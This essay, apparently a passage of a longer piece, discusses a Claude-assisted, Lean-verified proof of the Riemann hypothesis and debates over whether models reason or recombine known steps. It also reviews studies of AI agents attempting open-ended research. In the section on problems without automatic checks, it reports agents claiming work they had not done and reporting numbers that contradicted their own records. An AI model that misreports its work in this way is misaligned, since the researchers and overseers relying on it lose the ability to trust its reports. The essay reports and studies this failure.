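On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how closely the number of primes up to a given size follows a smooth formula.

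A person contributed much more to this proof than to the unit distance result. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the proof took months of repeated, expert-guided work, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Claude went well beyond Alpöge, but by his own account he had first steered the work towards a setting that resembled a simpler case the two had already explored.

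The proof derives from Stepanov's argument for a related problem. His argument limits how many solutions an equation can have by constructing a polynomial that is zero many times over at each solution. If the polynomial has degree 1,000 and is zero ten times over at every solution, there can be at most 100 solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of being zero many times over. Claude suggested imitating this property with a very long chain of theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain had about √X lifts.

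A computer checked every step of the finished proof, which Alpöge released as about 17 million lines of Lean. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) compiled all 175,187 files and found that the theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker also accepted the proof. These checks establish that the proof is correct, but not how much Lean's feedback guided the search for the proof's ideas.

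### What recombination has to explain

No training document contained either proof, so a model cannot have retrieved a complete proof, though it may well have retrieved parts. Torres cites a number theorist who says the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

Even when every technique in a proof is known, the techniques still have to be chosen and put in order. If a proof has 20 steps and there are 1,000 known techniques to choose from at each, there are 10⁶⁰ possible sequences, far too many for any checker to test. But if a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the proof in one attempt, 3,000 attempts give it a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof, which a checker can identify. To have a 1 in 1,000 chance over 20 steps, the model must choose correctly about 71% of the time at each step. Search and checking therefore help only if the model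 can already choose well. If approximate retrieval includes that ability, it includes much of what mathematicians call insight.

Kambhampati still explains the successes of reasoning models by approximate retrieval. He told Quanta Magazine that in mathematics and programming, a model can absorb enough examples of what the steps look like to assemble a plausible result, which something else can then verify. He also pointed out that many of the strongest systems rely on ordinary software to guide and check them. His reply fits those systems better than the unit distance proof, which was checked only after the model had finished.

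The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell agrees that reasoning models work, but worries that they may be right for the wrong reasons, which would make them hard to trust on other problems. A study by her group found that such models used surface-level shortcuts to solve puzzles resembling ARC's. A shortcut can produce the right grid in a small puzzle, but it is much harder to see how one could produce a long proof that passes every check.

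### Problems without an automatic check

If models succeed by combining steps that a program can verify, they should do much worse on tasks where no program can judge the answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between these two kinds of task, though they expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly.

Their main evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days for each and a model budget of $3,000, and asked the researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. The agent completed all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of its papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. It dropped its most ambitious goals within ten hours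 and left more than half of the model budget unspent. When other AI systems reviewed its work and pointed out flaws in the design, it mostly added caveats instead of changing its approach. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways on one of the two questions.

Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew that an AI had written them, but a larger test supports the same conclusion. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) had nine agents each write 15 follow-ups to scientific papers. None of the 135 met all the conditions set by the scientists who had proposed the questions. In 114 cases the agents failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work they had not done or reported numbers that contradicted their own records.

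These studies are better evidence that a gap exists than that it is growing, since showing growth would require running the same test on successive models. The gap also doesn't exactly match the division between checkable and uncheckable work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training method as good as a recent human one that the agents had not seen. The best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement, even though that improvement is easy to measure.

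The gap is also weak evidence for a deflationary account. Reinforcement learning needs a way to score a model's outputs, so progress should be faster where a program can supply the scores, however the model works internally. Failing to use a budget or abandoning a plan too early looks like poor judgement, which a system that reasons can also have.

### Whether human discovery would pass

Erdős's own construction combined a grid with existing number theory. According to Bloom, a person would have needed time, willingness, persistence and knowledge of existing theory to find the new construction. Wood thinks the experts who examined the proof would have found it if they had spent the same time looking for a counterexample. A definition of discovery that excludes recombining known methods would also exclude much good human mathematics.

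The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that AI reasoning depends on how well a model's training covers a field, and that human reasoning does not depend on training in this way. The second claim seems too strong, since people need years of study to work with infinite towers of number fields. But people need far less experience than models do, and on ARC's games they also cost less. Astra's run with the standard setup cost $26,098 for 55 private games, or about $475 a game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per game attempted, plus a bonus for each game completed.

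Mathematicians distinguish between using the available tools brilliantly and creating new ones. Timothy Gowers writes in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that he was relieved to learn the model had found a counterexample. A proof would probably have required a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He expects any remaining difference between people and models to be one of degree, and thinks even that would be hard to demonstrate.

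A proof could be judged by whether later work depends on its ideas. Bloom thinks mathematicians can learn something from the unit distance result about how deeply number theory bears on such problems, but that the result introduces no powerful new geometric tools. The Riemann proof is harder to judge because few people understand it yet. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the argument to thirteen statements that it does not prove.
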